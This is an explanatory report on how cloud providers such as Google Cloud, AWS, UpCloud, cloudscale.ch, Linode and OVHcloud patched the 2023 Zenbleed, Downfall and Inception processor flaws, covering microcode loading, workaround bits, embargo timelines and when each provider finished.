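# How cloud providers responded to the Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception processor flaws of 2023

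## How a processor flaw is fixed on a cloud server

In July and August 2023, security researchers published three flaws in widely used processors. Zenbleed and Inception affect chips made by AMD, and Downfall affects chips made by Intel. Each lets one program read the data of another program running on the same processor. This matters in the cloud because companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and often place several customers on one physical machine.

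A customer who rents part of a server can't install the fix for a processor flaw, as the server's owner can, because the fix is applied at a level of the machine that only the provider controls. The provider decides when to install it, and customers mostly learn of the result from a security bulletin, the provider's dated public statement on a flaw. How useful the bulletin is depends on what the provider had to do to its servers, and some fixes are far more disruptive than others.

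### How two customers come to share a core

A provider's physical server, called the host, runs software called a hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines (VMs) and keeps them apart. Each VM behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Customers whose VMs share a host are called tenants.

The host's processor contains many cores, each of which can run a program independently. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel sells as Hyper-Threading, one core runs two threads at once. The threads appear to the operating system as two processors, but they share much of the same hardware. *New CPU leaks (August 2023)*, an explainer for operators of the open-source platform Sovereign Cloud Stack, lists the register files, execution units and prediction buffers among the shared parts (Garloff and Pataky, 2023).

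The hypervisor gives each VM some virtual CPUs and assigns them to hardware threads as they have work to do. Unless the provider arranges otherwise, two customers' virtual CPUs can run on the two threads of one core, as Faggioli (2019) illustrated in a talk on scheduling for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Tenants may also take turns on the same thread, and traces of one tenant's work can still be in the core when the next tenant's work begins. Core scheduling, a Linux feature, lets tasks run on a core together only if they trust each other, but operating-system code on one thread remains exposed to the other, according to the Linux kernel's *Core Scheduling* documentation. Turning SMT off ends all sharing between threads, but it reduces performance, and tenants can still take turns on the same thread.

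Zenbleed and Downfall both expose the contents of vector registers. A register is a small storage slot that holds a value while the core works on it. A vector register is 128, 256 or 512 bits wide, so one instruction can process many values together. Ordinary software uses these registers all the time. *Zenbleed*, Ormandy's account of the flaw he discovered at Google, describes how the standard C function that measures the length of a piece of text compares 32 bytes at once against zero in a vector register to find where the text ends. Passwords and encryption keys pass through the same registers. The core allocates space for each register from a pool called the register file, which its two threads share, so a register has no fixed location.

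Fetching a value from main memory can take well over a hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a processor core predicts what the program will do next and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards the work and returns registers and memory to their earlier state. The discarded work is called transient execution. Caches and internal buffers may keep traces of it, and an attacker can sometimes recover data from those traces by timing later operations. Downfall and Inception leak data this way. In Zenbleed, the core makes a mistake while undoing the discarded work and leaves stale data in a register that the attacker can read.

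### Getting the fix onto the host

A processor's maker can change how some instructions behave after the chip has shipped by revising its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. The chip loses the update when it loses power, so the new microcode has to be loaded again at every start. *Microcode Loading*, from the developers of the open-source hypervisor Xen, recommends a firmware update or, failing that, loading by the operating system at boot, and advises against loading on a live machine if either is possible.

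This firmware is the BIOS, which starts the server before any operating system runs. AMD supplies its part as a package called AGESA, and each server maker builds that into BIOS updates for its own boards and tests them. The host must restart to use the new BIOS, which then applies the fix at every start. The drawback is that the fix must pass through several companies. For "Rome", AMD's second-generation EPYC server processor, AMD's *Cross-Process Information Leak* dates the Zenbleed microcode to 6 June 2023 and the AGESA package to 7 November, five months later. The server maker must then finish its own update. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7005*, on Inception, announced that every affected motherboard needed a BIOS update, which the company was still testing.

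Restarting a host also stops every VM on it, unless the provider moves them first. *Virtual machine preserving host updates for zero day patching in public cloud* (Schwartz, Hepkin and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Microsoft's Azure cloud, puts the downtime from a reboot at around ten minutes, and the VMs lose whatever they had cached in memory. Live migration avoids this. As Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* explains, the provider copies a VM's memory to another host while the VM keeps running, pauses it briefly to send the last changes, and resumes it on the new host. The pause is usually well under a second. But the provider needs free capacity on other hosts, and some VMs cannot be moved. Google, for example, stops and restarts VMs that have graphics processors (GPUs) attached, which run much AI work.

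Loading microcode at boot avoids relying on the server maker. Yu, Petkov and Raj, in *The Linux Microcode Loader*, describe how Linux reads the microcode from the initrd, a file that the kernel uses while starting up, and installs it on the cores very early in the boot. The host still has to restart, with the same consequences for its VMs. Linux reloads the microcode at every restart, so the fix lasts as long as the file stays in place. Xen's developers see another advantage in loading early, because the processor then already has its final set of features when the hypervisor decides how to use them.

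Late loading installs the microcode on a running host without a reboot. After the administrator runs one command, Xen checks that the update fits the processor and is newer than the current version, then stops all the CPUs together and updates them in parallel. The VMs stay on the host and pause only while the CPUs are stopped. The update is lost when the host restarts, but the same software package normally also supplies the microcode loaded at boot. CloudLinux, which makes a Linux distribution for hosting companies, therefore told customers fixing Zenbleed that they did not need to repeat the command.

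Updating a processor's microcode while software is running on it is risky. The two threads of a core share the engine that receives microcode, so an update loaded on one thread can alter an instruction that the other is executing, with unpredictable results. Linux makes every thread wait in a loop during the update, but some interrupts, such as those that report hardware errors, can still occur. An update may also remove a feature that running programs rely on. Yu and colleagues concluded that there was no general way to declare an update suitable for late loading, and Linux has left the method off by default since version 5.19. A later change by Gleixner made a partial test possible, because newer updates can specify a minimum revision that the processor must already be running.

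Operators have been less cautious than the kernel's manual. Intel (2023) noted in June that operators increasingly needed to load microcode while VMs were running. Xen's developers confirmed that the new microcode took effect when late-loaded, for Zenbleed in *x86/AMD* (2023) and for Downfall in *x86/Intel* (2023). A provider that trusted late loading could therefore fix both flaws without emptying any hosts, though it would still have had to test the update on its own machines.

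A control-register setting is quicker still. Only the operating system or hypervisor can change a processor's control registers, and some bits in them, called chicken bits, switch off individual features. For Zenbleed, Ormandy published a one-line Linux command that sets such a bit on every core. The host needs no reboot and its VMs keep running, perhaps more slowly. The host's software has to apply the setting again after every restart. Cooper (2023), in *x86/amd*, built this into Xen, which sets the bit only if the fixed microcode is missing and checks again after a late load. A week after publishing the patch, Xen's developers reported that it had disabled more bits than intended, in a register whose contents are not generally known, and that they could not say what the effect had been.

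On a host without the new microcode, the only remedy for Downfall is to disable AVX, a whole family of vector instructions, and doing so can slow software badly.

For some flaws, including Inception, the provider must also change the hypervisor or kernel code. According to Xen's *x86/AMD* (2023) advisory on Inception, a host with AMD's Zen 3 or Zen 4 processor design needs a hypervisor that discards the core's stored branch predictions each time a VM hands control to it, and new microcode to make that discarding effective. Even when microcode provides the main fix, hypervisor makers can differ about what else is necessary. For Downfall, VMware told customers that they needed no hypervisor patch, only firmware from the hardware vendor, while Xen's developers issued new releases on four branches, partly so that the hypervisor could report to the operating systems inside VMs that the host was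 safe.

New hypervisor code is stored on the host's disk, so it survives a restart. Whether the host must restart to install it depends on the provider's tools. Microsoft can hot-patch a running host by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a corrected copy, which its engineers say takes milliseconds. For larger changes, Azure suspends the VMs in memory, restarts only the host's operating system and resumes the VMs, typically after about 30 seconds. That restart does not run the BIOS again, so a firmware update still needs a full reboot. Google Cloud also applies some light hypervisor upgrades while the VMs stay on the host.

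### Why a tenant cannot install the microcode

A tenant has full control of the operating system inside a VM and can run the same update command there, but it has no effect. Loading microcode means writing to a special register, and the hypervisor intercepts the write. Przywara (2009), in *KVM*, made the KVM hypervisor ignore such writes after Windows 7 guests tried to update AMD processors. Xu Tian (2012), in *microcode*, reported a failed update inside a VM to Red Hat, the Linux company, which closed the report as "not a bug". Blocking the update is justified because microcode governs the core for everyone who uses it, so a tenant who could replace it could change how the processor behaves for other tenants.

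The security company Wiz adds in *Zenbleed* that tenants cannot set the control-register bit from inside a VM either. Wiz also suggests that tenants read the microcode version from inside the VM to see whether the host is up to date, but this advice is less reliable. In the 2012 case, Red Hat explained that KVM always returned the same version number to its guests, whatever the host was running. For Downfall, Linux in an affected VM may report "Unknown: Dependent on hypervisor status", which the Linux kernel's *GDS* documentation reserves for guests that cannot find out whether the host's processor is protected.

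A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine rented to one customer, with no provider hypervisor between the customer's operating system and the processor. The customer can load microcode, either at boot or while the system is running, and set the control register, and should do both without waiting for the provider. Customers who run their own hypervisor must patch that too. Responsibility for firmware is less clear. Providers generally control the BIOS, and Google stops and restarts bare-metal machines for host maintenance.

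### From discovery to the last host

A response begins when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the processor's maker. Ormandy's team reported Zenbleed to AMD on 15 May 2023. An embargo follows, during which only the finder, the vendor and chosen partners know of the flaw, and the vendor and partners prepare their fixes. The embargo can last for months. Cooper wrote Xen's Downfall patch (2023, *x86/spec-ctrl*) on 4 January and released it on 8 August, the day the flaw became public. Cooper's Inception patch (2023, also headed *x86/spec-ctrl*) dates from 15 June and was released on 8 August too. Some of Xen's developers thus had about seven months' notice of Downfall and eight weeks' notice of Inception. It is unclear from these dates which cloud providers had as much.

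The embargo ends when the flaw is published, which can happen early. Zenbleed became public on 24 July, fifteen days before the agreed date. A provider that has not finished by then must test the fix on its own mix of hardware and install it in batches, since a bad update sent everywhere at once could take down the whole fleet. The pace also depends on capacity. Google's scheduling software accounts for how full its data centres are and how many of one customer's VMs it may move together. Garloff and Pataky cite a rule that gives providers on Sovereign Cloud Stack a month from the time a fix becomes available. The response is complete when the provider has fixed its last affected host.

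The exposure window is the time from a flaw's public disclosure until the last host is fixed. After disclosure, any attacker can read how the flaw works and, in Zenbleed's case, download a working exploit. Patching other hosts does not protect a tenant on an unpatched one, so the window closes only with the last fix. A provider that fixes every host under embargo has no exposure window. One that waited for AMD's AGESA package before fixing Zenbleed on Rome had a window of at least 106 days, although AMD's microcode was dated seven weeks before disclosure.

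The table below gives the basic facts about the three flaws. Garloff and Pataky list fourth-generation Xeon server chips, code-named Sapphire Rapids, as affected by Downfall, but Microsoft (2023) lists them as unaffected, and the table follows Microsoft.

| Flaw | CVE number (public identifier) | Processors affected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed | CVE-2023-20593 | AMD Zen 2, including second-generation EPYC ("Rome") | 24 July 2023 |
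| Downfall | CVE-2022-40982 | Intel Core, 6th to 11th generation; Xeon Scalable, 1st to 3rd generation | 8 August 2023 |
| Inception | CVE-2023-20569 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4, including first- to fourth-generation EPYC | 8 August 2023 |

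## Zenbleed: the register leak and the early release of its fix

Zenbleed was the first of the three flaws to become public. AMD had a working fix for its server chips nine days after Google reported the flaw. The fix came out ahead of schedule, but some operators waited months for a version they could install.

### How the leak works

AMD's Zen 2 processors have 256-bit vector registers called YMM registers. The lower half of each one also serves as a 128-bit register, called XMM. The core uses a register allocation table to track where each register's contents are stored in the register file, which Ormandy compares to the bookkeeping a program does when it allocates and frees memory.

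If half of a register contains only zeros, the core doesn't store them. It sets a flag called the z-bit in the table and frees the space for other registers. The vzeroupper instruction clears the upper halves of the YMM registers, which a Zen 2 core does by setting their z-bits and freeing the space. Programs run vzeroupper very often because code that mixes 128-bit and 256-bit instructions can otherwise make the core wait for upper bits it doesn't need.

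The leak starts when the core guesses which way a branch in the program will go and runs vzeroupper speculatively. It sets the flag and frees the space, which another register, perhaps one that belongs to a different program, then fills with data. When the core discovers that it guessed wrong, it undoes the instruction by clearing the flag. It then treats the old space as the upper half of the attacker's register again, although that space now holds the other register's data. In software, this mistake is called a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given back.

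According to the public announcement, *CVE-2023-20593* (Ormandy, 2023), the rollback fails only when an instruction that uses an optimisation for merging XMM registers, a register rename and a mispredicted vzeroupper all enter the core's floating-point unit at the same time. Ormandy's simplest example uses four instructions. The first converts an integer to a floating-point number, which triggers the merge optimisation. The second copies one vector register to another, which causes the rename. The third is a conditional jump over the fourth, vzeroupper. When the program takes the jump but the processor has predicted that it won't, vzeroupper runs speculatively and the bug can occur.

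It took some work to make a processor guess wrong repeatedly on purpose, but Ormandy's best variant leaks about 30 kb per core per second. Even if kb means kilobits, that is 3,750 bytes a second, more than 100 times the length of a 256-bit encryption key. The attacker can't choose which data leaks, because it is whatever the register file happened to hold, but Ormandy judged the rate high enough to capture keys and passwords as users log in.

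Cloudflare noted on the day of disclosure that an attacker can recover the data without timing measurements. Xen's developers classed Zenbleed as a processor malfunction, not a speculative side channel. They also warned that it could, with very low probability, corrupt the registers of ordinary software and cause calculation errors.

Google found the flaw through an error of that sort. Ormandy was testing processors with randomly generated programs, using the chip's performance counters to steer the generator towards unusual behaviour. The test tool ran each program twice, the second time with added instructions that force the processor to finish pending work before it continues. The two versions may run at different speeds, but they should produce the same result. On 9 May 2023 the results of one pair differed, and within five days the team understood how serious the cause was.

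### What an attacker can read

The C library's routines for comparing strings and copying memory use vector registers, as its string-length function does. A program that checks a password or copies a key is likely to call one of them. Xen's developers added that the flaw can expose keys and plaintext from the processor's built-in encryption instructions.

How much leaks therefore depends on the software running on the host. The OpenBSD developer Theo de Raadt, quoted in *Zenbleed - CVE-2023-20593*, a page on a site that examines the security of the OpenBSD operating system, wrote that OpenBSD uses these vector instructions less than Linux or Windows does. On Linux systems with the standard GNU C library, he wrote, simple string and memory copies put secrets into the register file, where an attacker can easily extract them.

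A columnist for Hackaday, a site for hardware enthusiasts, ran the published exploit in a VM on a server with an EPYC 7302P, a Rome processor, and read log messages from the host's operating system. The columnist then installed AMD's microcode on the host and repeated the test, and the leak had stopped. This shows that data can leak from the host into a VM, across the boundary that cloud customers depend on. But this was a single test on a privately owned server, so it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to catch something valuable from another customer in a busy data centre.

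Ormandy wrote in his announcement that turning off SMT does not close the leak. The register file can still hold values from whatever ran on the core earlier, and Xen's developers warned that an attacker can read data from a more privileged context as well as from the sibling thread.

An attack is also very hard to notice because the exploit makes no system calls and needs no privileges, so monitoring software has nothing obvious to record. Ormandy knew of no reliable way to detect exploitation and considered it hopeless to scan programs for suspicious uses of vzeroupper. AMD said at the time that it was unaware of any attacks, but this is weak reassurance because an attack would leave so little evidence. A tenant whose provider patched late therefore has almost no way to find out whether anyone read its data before the patch.

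AMD rated the flaw "medium". Cloudflare reported an initial severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and linked it to the precise timing involved, which is difficult to achieve without native code (code compiled to run directly on the processor). That difficulty helps protect against malicious web pages but does little for cloud customers, because anyone who rents a VM can run native code in it. Google's technical write-up, quoted in iTnews' *Meet Zenbleed, a speculative execution bug hitting AMD processors*, described the flaw as severe and easy to exploit. MarcB, a server operator commenting on the Linux news site LWN, found that the exploit worked "scaringly well" and compared it to Meltdown, the Intel flaw that alarmed the industry in 2018.

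### The microcode and the workaround bit

AMD's main fix was new microcode that makes the processor clear the upper half of the register properly. The July 2023 release covered EPYC Rome. Bonaccorso (2023), in *amd64-microcode security update*, warned users of the Linux distribution Debian that most of the affected Ryzen desktop and laptop chips had no update yet.

The workaround, which Ormandy's one-line command applies, sets bit 9 of a control register called DE_CFG. Cooper (2023), in *Re: Xen Security Advisory 433*, explained that this turns off floating-point move elimination. That feature lets the core copy one vector register to another by changing the allocation table, without moving any data. The exploit includes such a copy. The setting can be applied on any Zen 2 chip, and in July it was the only remedy available for most Ryzen processors.

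The two remedies affect performance differently. In a blog post of 8 August, Google described the overhead of the Zenbleed fix as "statistically insignificant", against as much as 50% for Downfall on some workloads, but gave no benchmark results for either claim. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zenbleed Vulnerability Fix Tested* gives results for the workaround bit, which the magazine set on two desktop chips. Average performance across many-threaded programs fell by about 1% on a 16-core Ryzen 9 3950X and 2.2% on a six-core Ryzen 5 3600, but a ray-tracing renderer ran 16% slower on both chips, and a molecular simulation program ran 9% slower. Other programs ran a few per cent faster, which suggests that some of the smaller differences are noise.

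The magazine expected AMD's microcode to set the same bit and so slow processors by about the same amount. Cooper, who wrote Xen's patch, called the microcode "far more performant" than the bit, which fits Google's finding better. A provider with Rome hosts therefore had no strong performance reason to delay the microcode and some reason to avoid relying on the bit for long.

The workaround also caused problems. The first version of Xen's patch mistakenly cut a 64-bit value down to 32 bits. According to the correction quoted in *Re: Xen Security Advisory 433* (Solar Designer, 2023), this disabled workarounds for other defects in Zen 2 processors. Administrators who patched promptly could therefore have reopened older bugs for a week. On 25 July, a day after its first changes, OpenBSD (2023) issued another kernel patch because some hypervisors did not yet handle a guest operating system's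 attempt to set the bit.

Checking a host's microcode was also confusing. Debian (2023) shipped revision 0x0830107a for Rome in July, and Ubuntu (2023) shipped the same one. Petkov's *x86/CPU/AMD* corrected wrong revision numbers in the Linux kernel's first Zenbleed patch and set 0x0830107a as the minimum that Linux accepts as safe. In the current version of its bulletin, AMD tells customers to install 0x0830107B or higher, without explaining the difference. An operator who followed the bulletin would count a host with the July package as unpatched, while Linux would report it as fixed.

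### How the fix came out early

The finders logged the disclosure in the README file that accompanied their exploit. Schmidt (2023) quoted the log from Google's security-research repository in *Re: CVE-2023-20593*, the day after disclosure. A computer hardware forum user also copied the whole log into Peter_Brosdahl's thread *Zenbleed Is a Vulnerability That Affects All AMD Zen 2 Processors*, and that copy matches Schmidt's quotation.

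According to this log, AMD reproduced the flaw on 17 May, two days after receiving the report, and Google's researchers sent it a reliable exploit the same day. On 19 May the researchers began to notify the major makers of kernels and hypervisors. AMD supplied a trial version of the Rome microcode on 23 May, and the researchers confirmed the next day that it worked. On 30 May AMD told them that it had sent a security notice to its partners. AMD's bulletin dates the finished Rome server microcode to 6 June, about two months before the agreed disclosure date of 8 August. The two sides met on 12 June to discuss progress.

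According to the log, AMD "unexpectedly" published patches on 20 July. Google's blog post dates the fix to 19 July, which is also the date in the version number of Debian's package for the July microcode. The log doesn't include where AMD published the patches. According to a mirror of linux-firmware, the shared collection from which Linux distributions take their firmware, the Zen 2 microcode file was added only on 24 July, at 08:29 US Eastern time. Ormandy's public announcement followed two hours later, so many Linux administrators got the fix and a working exploit on the same morning.

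In its log, Google attributed the early release to AMD, while Xen's developers wrote only that "the discoverer chose to publish details ahead of this timeline". Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, because AMD released the fix early and Google then published the details and the exploit without waiting for the agreed date. A good argument for bringing the announcement forward is that attackers can study public patches and may work out what they repair, while defenders who haven't heard about the flaw have no reason to hurry. The argument for waiting is that Ormandy's exploit gave every attacker a finished tool when owners of most Ryzen chips had no microcode fix and several software makers had not finished their updates.

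The change of date disrupted the preparations of people who had known about the flaw for weeks. Xen's developers left its public identifier out of their first advisory, and in *Xen Security Advisory 433 v2 (CVE-2023-20593)* (2023) they blamed "the rush of timelines repeatedly moving underfoot". The rush may also have caused a more serious error in their patch, though they did not say so. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the flaw, could not tell at first whether the new Linux firmware contained the fix. Later that morning AMD confirmed to the magazine that patches existed for Rome, but gave no date for Ryzen patches.

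The early microcode release in July also included the fix for Inception on Zen 3 processors, more than two weeks before that flaw became public. According to a changelog on Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu's developers manage their packages, the maintainers had not known about Inception and "lucked out" because they always shipped every available microcode update.

### Who knew in advance

Google's own staff found Zenbleed, so the company knew about it six days before AMD did. The log doesn't list the kernel and hypervisor makers that Google began to notify on 19 May, or the partners that received AMD's notice, so it doesn't show which other cloud companies had warning.

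Some recipients can be identified from their own records. The Linux kernel's developers were among them, as the kernel's Zenbleed patch (Petkov, 2023, *x86/cpu/amd*) is dated 15 July, five days before AMD's early release. Like Xen's patch, it sets the workaround bit whenever the processor lacks the new microcode. *CVE-2023-20593 hw* (2023), Red Hat's public tracking entry for the flaw, dates from 27 June and carries the number AMD-SN-7008. SN is the log's abbreviation for the security notice that AMD sent to its partners, so Red Hat very probably learned of Zenbleed from that notice, four weeks before the public did.

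Linux distributions, which package microcode for most Linux servers, heard much later as a group. The log shows that Google first proposed notifying them privately on 21 July, because the fix was already out. Surviving message headers suggest that Ormandy had written to the distributions' private mailing list on the afternoon of 20 July, California time, and that he wrote again on 22 July. At best, a distribution that depended on this list had four days' notice, two of them a weekend.

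Several distributions still responded quickly. Debian and Ubuntu released the Rome microcode by 25 July. AlmaLinux, a free distribution built to be compatible with Red Hat's, had a package ready for testing on the day of disclosure and released it three days later (AlmaLinux, *Zenbleed Patch Release*, 2023).

Red Hat had four weeks' notice but was much slower. Its first security updates for Zenbleed came on 22 August and covered only two older releases under extended support. Customers on the current version, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, waited until 12 September, 50 days after disclosure, and those on version 8 waited another week. Paying customers complained on the tracking entry. One, Kilian Cavalotti, pointed out that Red Hat's website listed its kernel packages as "not affected", which was true but irrelevant because the fix was in microcode. Early warning clearly wasn't enough to ensure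 a fast release. Operators running Red Hat's software on Rome servers waited longer for Red Hat's release process than the full embargo would have lasted after AMD notified its partners.

### Waiting for the server maker

AMD's bulletin recommended that operators of EPYC Rome servers install the microcode directly and that users of other affected chips wait for a BIOS update containing a new AGESA package. From July, the Rome fix was available to anyone whose operating system or hypervisor could load the microcode file. But some operators take microcode only from their server maker, as Xen's manual recommends. They could not get the Rome fix until their server maker distributed the AGESA package of 7 November.

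During those months an operator could keep to the usual practice, which left hosts exposed to a published exploit, or load the microcode through software. Large cloud providers with their own engineers could make that change easily. A small hosting company, or a business running its own virtualisation servers, might not have realised that it needed to, particularly if it installed every BIOS update and believed its machines were current. AMD's 6 June date could add to the confusion, because the microcode was not public until the second half of July.

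Operators who rented out cheaper servers built on Ryzen chips were worse off. MarcB reported on LWN that the July microcode protected the company's EPYC machines but did not apply to its small servers with Ryzen PRO processors. Those servers needed the workaround bit, set either by hand after each restart or by a recent enough Linux kernel. When AMD's first list of target dates appeared, a poster named alice called the announcement "a disaster" in *Re: CVE-2023-20593* (2023), because AMD had fixed only EPYC.

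AMD missed most of those targets. The table compares the dates it gave in July with the firmware packages' release dates now listed in its bulletin.

| Processors | AMD's target in July 2023 | AGESA package released |
|---|---|---|
| Threadripper 3000 (high-end desktop) | October 2023 | 21 November 2023 |
| Threadripper PRO 3000WX (workstation) | November to December 2023 | 29 November 2023 and 11 January 2024 |
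| Ryzen 7020 (laptop) | December 2023 | 3 January 2024 |
| Ryzen 5000, Zen 2 models (laptop) | December 2023 | 25 January 2024 |
| Ryzen 4000 (laptop) | November 2023 | 29 February 2024 |
| Ryzen 3000 and 4000 (desktop) | November to December 2023 | 7 February to 20 March 2024 |

The last desktop package came 240 days after disclosure, and Tom's Hardware doubted that motherboard makers would pass the fix on for every board.

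On 21 January 2025, Ormandy (2025) reported in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* that a computer maker seemed to have leaked the patch for another, undisclosed AMD flaw through a BIOS update. Unlike in the earlier case, the shared Linux firmware collection did not have the fix. The BIOS file was the only public copy, so administrators who load microcode through Linux had no fix to install.

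## When cloud providers fixed Zenbleed

Google Cloud published its Zenbleed bulletin on 24 July 2023, the day the flaw became public, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Two much smaller companies, cloudscale.ch in Switzerland and UpCloud in Finland, fixed their servers that same night. AWS reported on 28 July that it had finished its fixes. Companies that rent out whole physical machines left much of the work to their customers, and several large providers seem to have published nothing about their hosts.

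### Fixed by the next morning

Google Cloud rated the flaw "High" in its bulletin, GCP-2023-020. It said it had applied the necessary fixes to its server fleet, including the servers behind Google Cloud Platform, and that its tests showed no effect on performance. It did not say when or how it had installed the fixes. Google revised the bulletin on 26 July without recording what it had changed, so the first version may have read differently. The security company Wiz reported the same day that Google had patched all its hosts, so Google had made the claim by then.

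The most detailed account of a rollout is cloudscale.ch's *Mitigation of CVE-2023-20593 (Zenbleed)*. The company mainly uses AMD processors, and its engineers ran Ormandy's published exploit to confirm that their own servers were vulnerable. They considered a BIOS update, the chicken bit and the new microcode. They tested only the last two in the lab, since they could apply either one to a host without stopping its VMs. They chose the microcode because they expected the chicken bit to reduce performance a lot.

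After the engineers loaded the microcode, the exploit stopped working in the lab and the machines stayed stable. They ran their test suite, updated a few production hosts individually and then the rest in batches. They patched the last host at 01:33 Swiss time on 25 July, about nine hours after Ormandy's announcement.

To move that fast, cloudscale.ch set aside two of its own rules. It normally gives customers two weeks' notice of maintenance, but this time it gave none. It also normally works on its two locations on separate days, so that a bad update can't hit both copies for customers who keep their systems in each, but this time it updated both in one night. The lab test showed only that the microcode stopped one exploit, and a few hours of testing can't reveal a fault that appears only after days of heavy use. However, Google's researchers had confirmed in May that AMD's trial microcode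 fixed the flaw, so the risk was fairly low.

UpCloud was about as quick but published less detail. Ruostemaa (2023) wrote in *The discovery and mitigation of AMD Zen CPU vulnerability aka Zenbleed*, on the company's blog, that the flaw potentially affected most of its servers and that it had live-patched all of them by the end of 24 July, UTC. That allows nine and a half hours at most. UpCloud published the post at 15:43 GMT the next day, almost 16 hours after the work had ended, so customers who relied on the blog learned of the flaw and the fix together.

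The post is unclear about which fix UpCloud installed. Ruostemaa called it AMD's microcode but described a register setting that turns off a floating-point optimisation, which is how the chicken bit works. Either fix stops the leak and can be applied to a running host. They differ mainly in how much they slow the processor, and UpCloud reported no loss of overall server performance in its tests.

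The day after disclosure, the Swedish web host Oderland also reported that it had updated all its vulnerable servers. Its notice, *Information about the AMD Zen vulnerability (“Zenbleed”)*, clearly overstated the threat by telling customers that a website could carry out the attack through JavaScript. Cloudflare had written a day earlier that nobody had yet demonstrated an attack through a browser.

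Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and protects other companies' websites, and it didn't rent out VMs. In its post on 24 July, it said it was still installing AMD's microcode across its fleet and that the network would "soon be protected". The post gives no completion date.

### AWS and Linode

AWS first told customers that it would deploy the patch after testing it. It has since replaced that notice with a final version, but Wiz and the trade site SecurityWeek recorded the earlier wording. Naraine reports in *Wiz Says 62% of AWS Environments Exposed to Zenbleed Exploitation* that AWS was still testing when Wiz published its research note on Wednesday 26 July. The 62% in the headline is the share of AWS customer environments in Wiz's data that ran at least one instance (AWS's word for a VM) on a Zen 2 processor. It doesn't measure how many machines were vulnerable.

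AWS dated the final bulletin, AWS-2023-004, 3:30 p.m. Pacific on 28 July, a little over four days after Ormandy's announcement. AWS named four affected instance families, C5a, C5ad, G4ad and G5, and said it had applied the updated microcode to all of them. Customers didn't need to do anything. AWS didn't describe its tests or the order in which it updated its hosts, so it is impossible to tell how it divided the four days between testing and rollout.

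cloudscale.ch also tested before it deployed. It spent an evening on work that took AWS several days, and the larger company had good reasons for taking longer. A microcode fault that crashed hosts would have hurt far more customers at AWS. Other organisations also took days over the same update. AlmaLinux held its package back for three days, until many users and companies had installed it without reporting problems. AWS also maintained that its hypervisor already stopped one customer from reading another's data, and a company that believed this would have seen less danger in a few days of testing.

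AWS customers were at risk during those days, though, because attackers already had a working exploit and customers couldn't install the microcode themselves. Wiz advised customers of providers other than Google to identify their Zen 2 instances and secure them in other ways until the providers announced a fix.

Linode, a cloud company owned by Akamai, finished between the overnight group and AWS. Its announcement, *Information on AMD Zenbleed*, is dated 26 July on its blog index. Linode wrote that the flaw affected some of its hosts, and that it had implemented AMD's recommended mitigations and confirmed its systems were no longer vulnerable. It didn't name the mitigation or explain how it had checked.

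Unlike Google, AWS and UpCloud, Linode told customers what they might do about any data that had already leaked. It suggested that those on affected hosts replace their secrets, including encryption keys, passwords and the keys used to log in to servers. This was sensible because a patch can't recover a key that an attacker has already copied, and an attack leaves almost no trace.

The advice was hard to follow because customers could not always tell whether their VM had run on an affected processor. *How can I tell if my server was affected by Zenbleed?* lists the four Rome models in Linode's fleet, the EPYC 7542, 7642, 7702 and 7F72, and gives two ways to identify a VM's processor. A Linux system file shows the processor on which the VM last booted, and a program called cpuid shows the one it is using now. The two can differ if the provider has moved the VM to another host since it booted.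 Neither shows where the VM ran in between, so a customer whose VM had been on a Zen 2 host for part of July could get a clean result from both.

### Servers that customers had to fix

*CVE-2023-20593/Zenbleed*, from the French provider OVHcloud, listed the company's public cloud, hosted private cloud and web hosting as "not impacted" and 15 ranges of bare-metal servers as potentially affected. It didn't explain whether the unaffected products ran on other processors or had already received the fix. Tenants would reach the same practical conclusion either way, but the list would show how quickly OVHcloud had patched only if those products had already been fixed.

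OVHcloud expected attacks soon and gave its bare-metal customers two ways to protect themselves. They could install their operating system's firmware package, which loads the new microcode at the next boot, or a newer Linux kernel, which sets the chicken bit if the microcode is missing. It recommended the kernel first because that worked even if AMD hadn't released microcode for the customer's chip. It advised against setting the bit by hand, which it considered risky.

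OVHcloud was also working on two fixes of its own. Many of its servers contact its network before they load anything from disk, and it planned to deliver the microcode at that point, so that customers would only need to restart their servers. The other fix was new motherboard firmware, which it expected within months. It would install this on newly delivered servers, but existing customers would have to request it from the support team. OVHcloud's *Mitigate the Zenbleed Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server* (2023), a later copy of the guide, notes in a correction dated 22 August that the network method didn't work on Ryzen servers, servers without a public internet address or servers that used the older style of BIOS boot.

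Two other companies that rent out physical machines were in a similar position. Equinix's *An Update On the AMD Zen 2 CPU Vulnerability*, published in the week of disclosure, told customers that the company was waiting for firmware from its hardware suppliers and working on new operating-system images. Until then, customers could boot a system that already included the fix or set the chicken bit themselves, which Equinix reminded them to do at every start. Hivelocity, responding to a customer's question about the flaw, posted that Ubuntu and Debian users should look to those systems' updates and that it was working with Supermicro on a BIOS release.

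Customers who acted on this advice could protect themselves quickly. Sandecki (2023), writing for Ubuntu, noted that all affected Ubuntu users had access to the available microcode within 24 hours of the announcement. Customers who never read the advice stayed exposed until they received a firmware update, if they ever did.

OVHcloud told customers that the risk from Zenbleed was probably low if only trusted people ran code on the machine, and higher if they used it for shared hosting or to sell virtual servers. A small hosting company that rents an OVHcloud machine and sells VMs on it is also a provider. Its customers depended on it to install the microcode, and OVHcloud couldn't do that for them.

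### The statements side by side

The table gives the date of each provider's statement, or the date of the work where the provider gave one.

| Provider | Date (2023) | Claim | Method | Products covered | Customer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 24 July, revised 26 July | Fixes already on the server fleet | Not described | Google Cloud Platform servers | None |
| Cloudflare | 24 July | Rollout under way | Microcode | All potentially affected servers | None mentioned |
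| UpCloud | Work done by end of 24 July UTC; post 25 July, 15:43 GMT | All affected servers fixed | Live patch, described as microcode | All potentially affected servers | None |
| cloudscale.ch | Work done 25 July, 01:33 CEST | Last host fixed | Microcode on running hosts, in batches | Both cloud locations | None mentioned |
| Oderland | 25 July | All vulnerable servers updated | Microcode | Its AMD servers | None mentioned |
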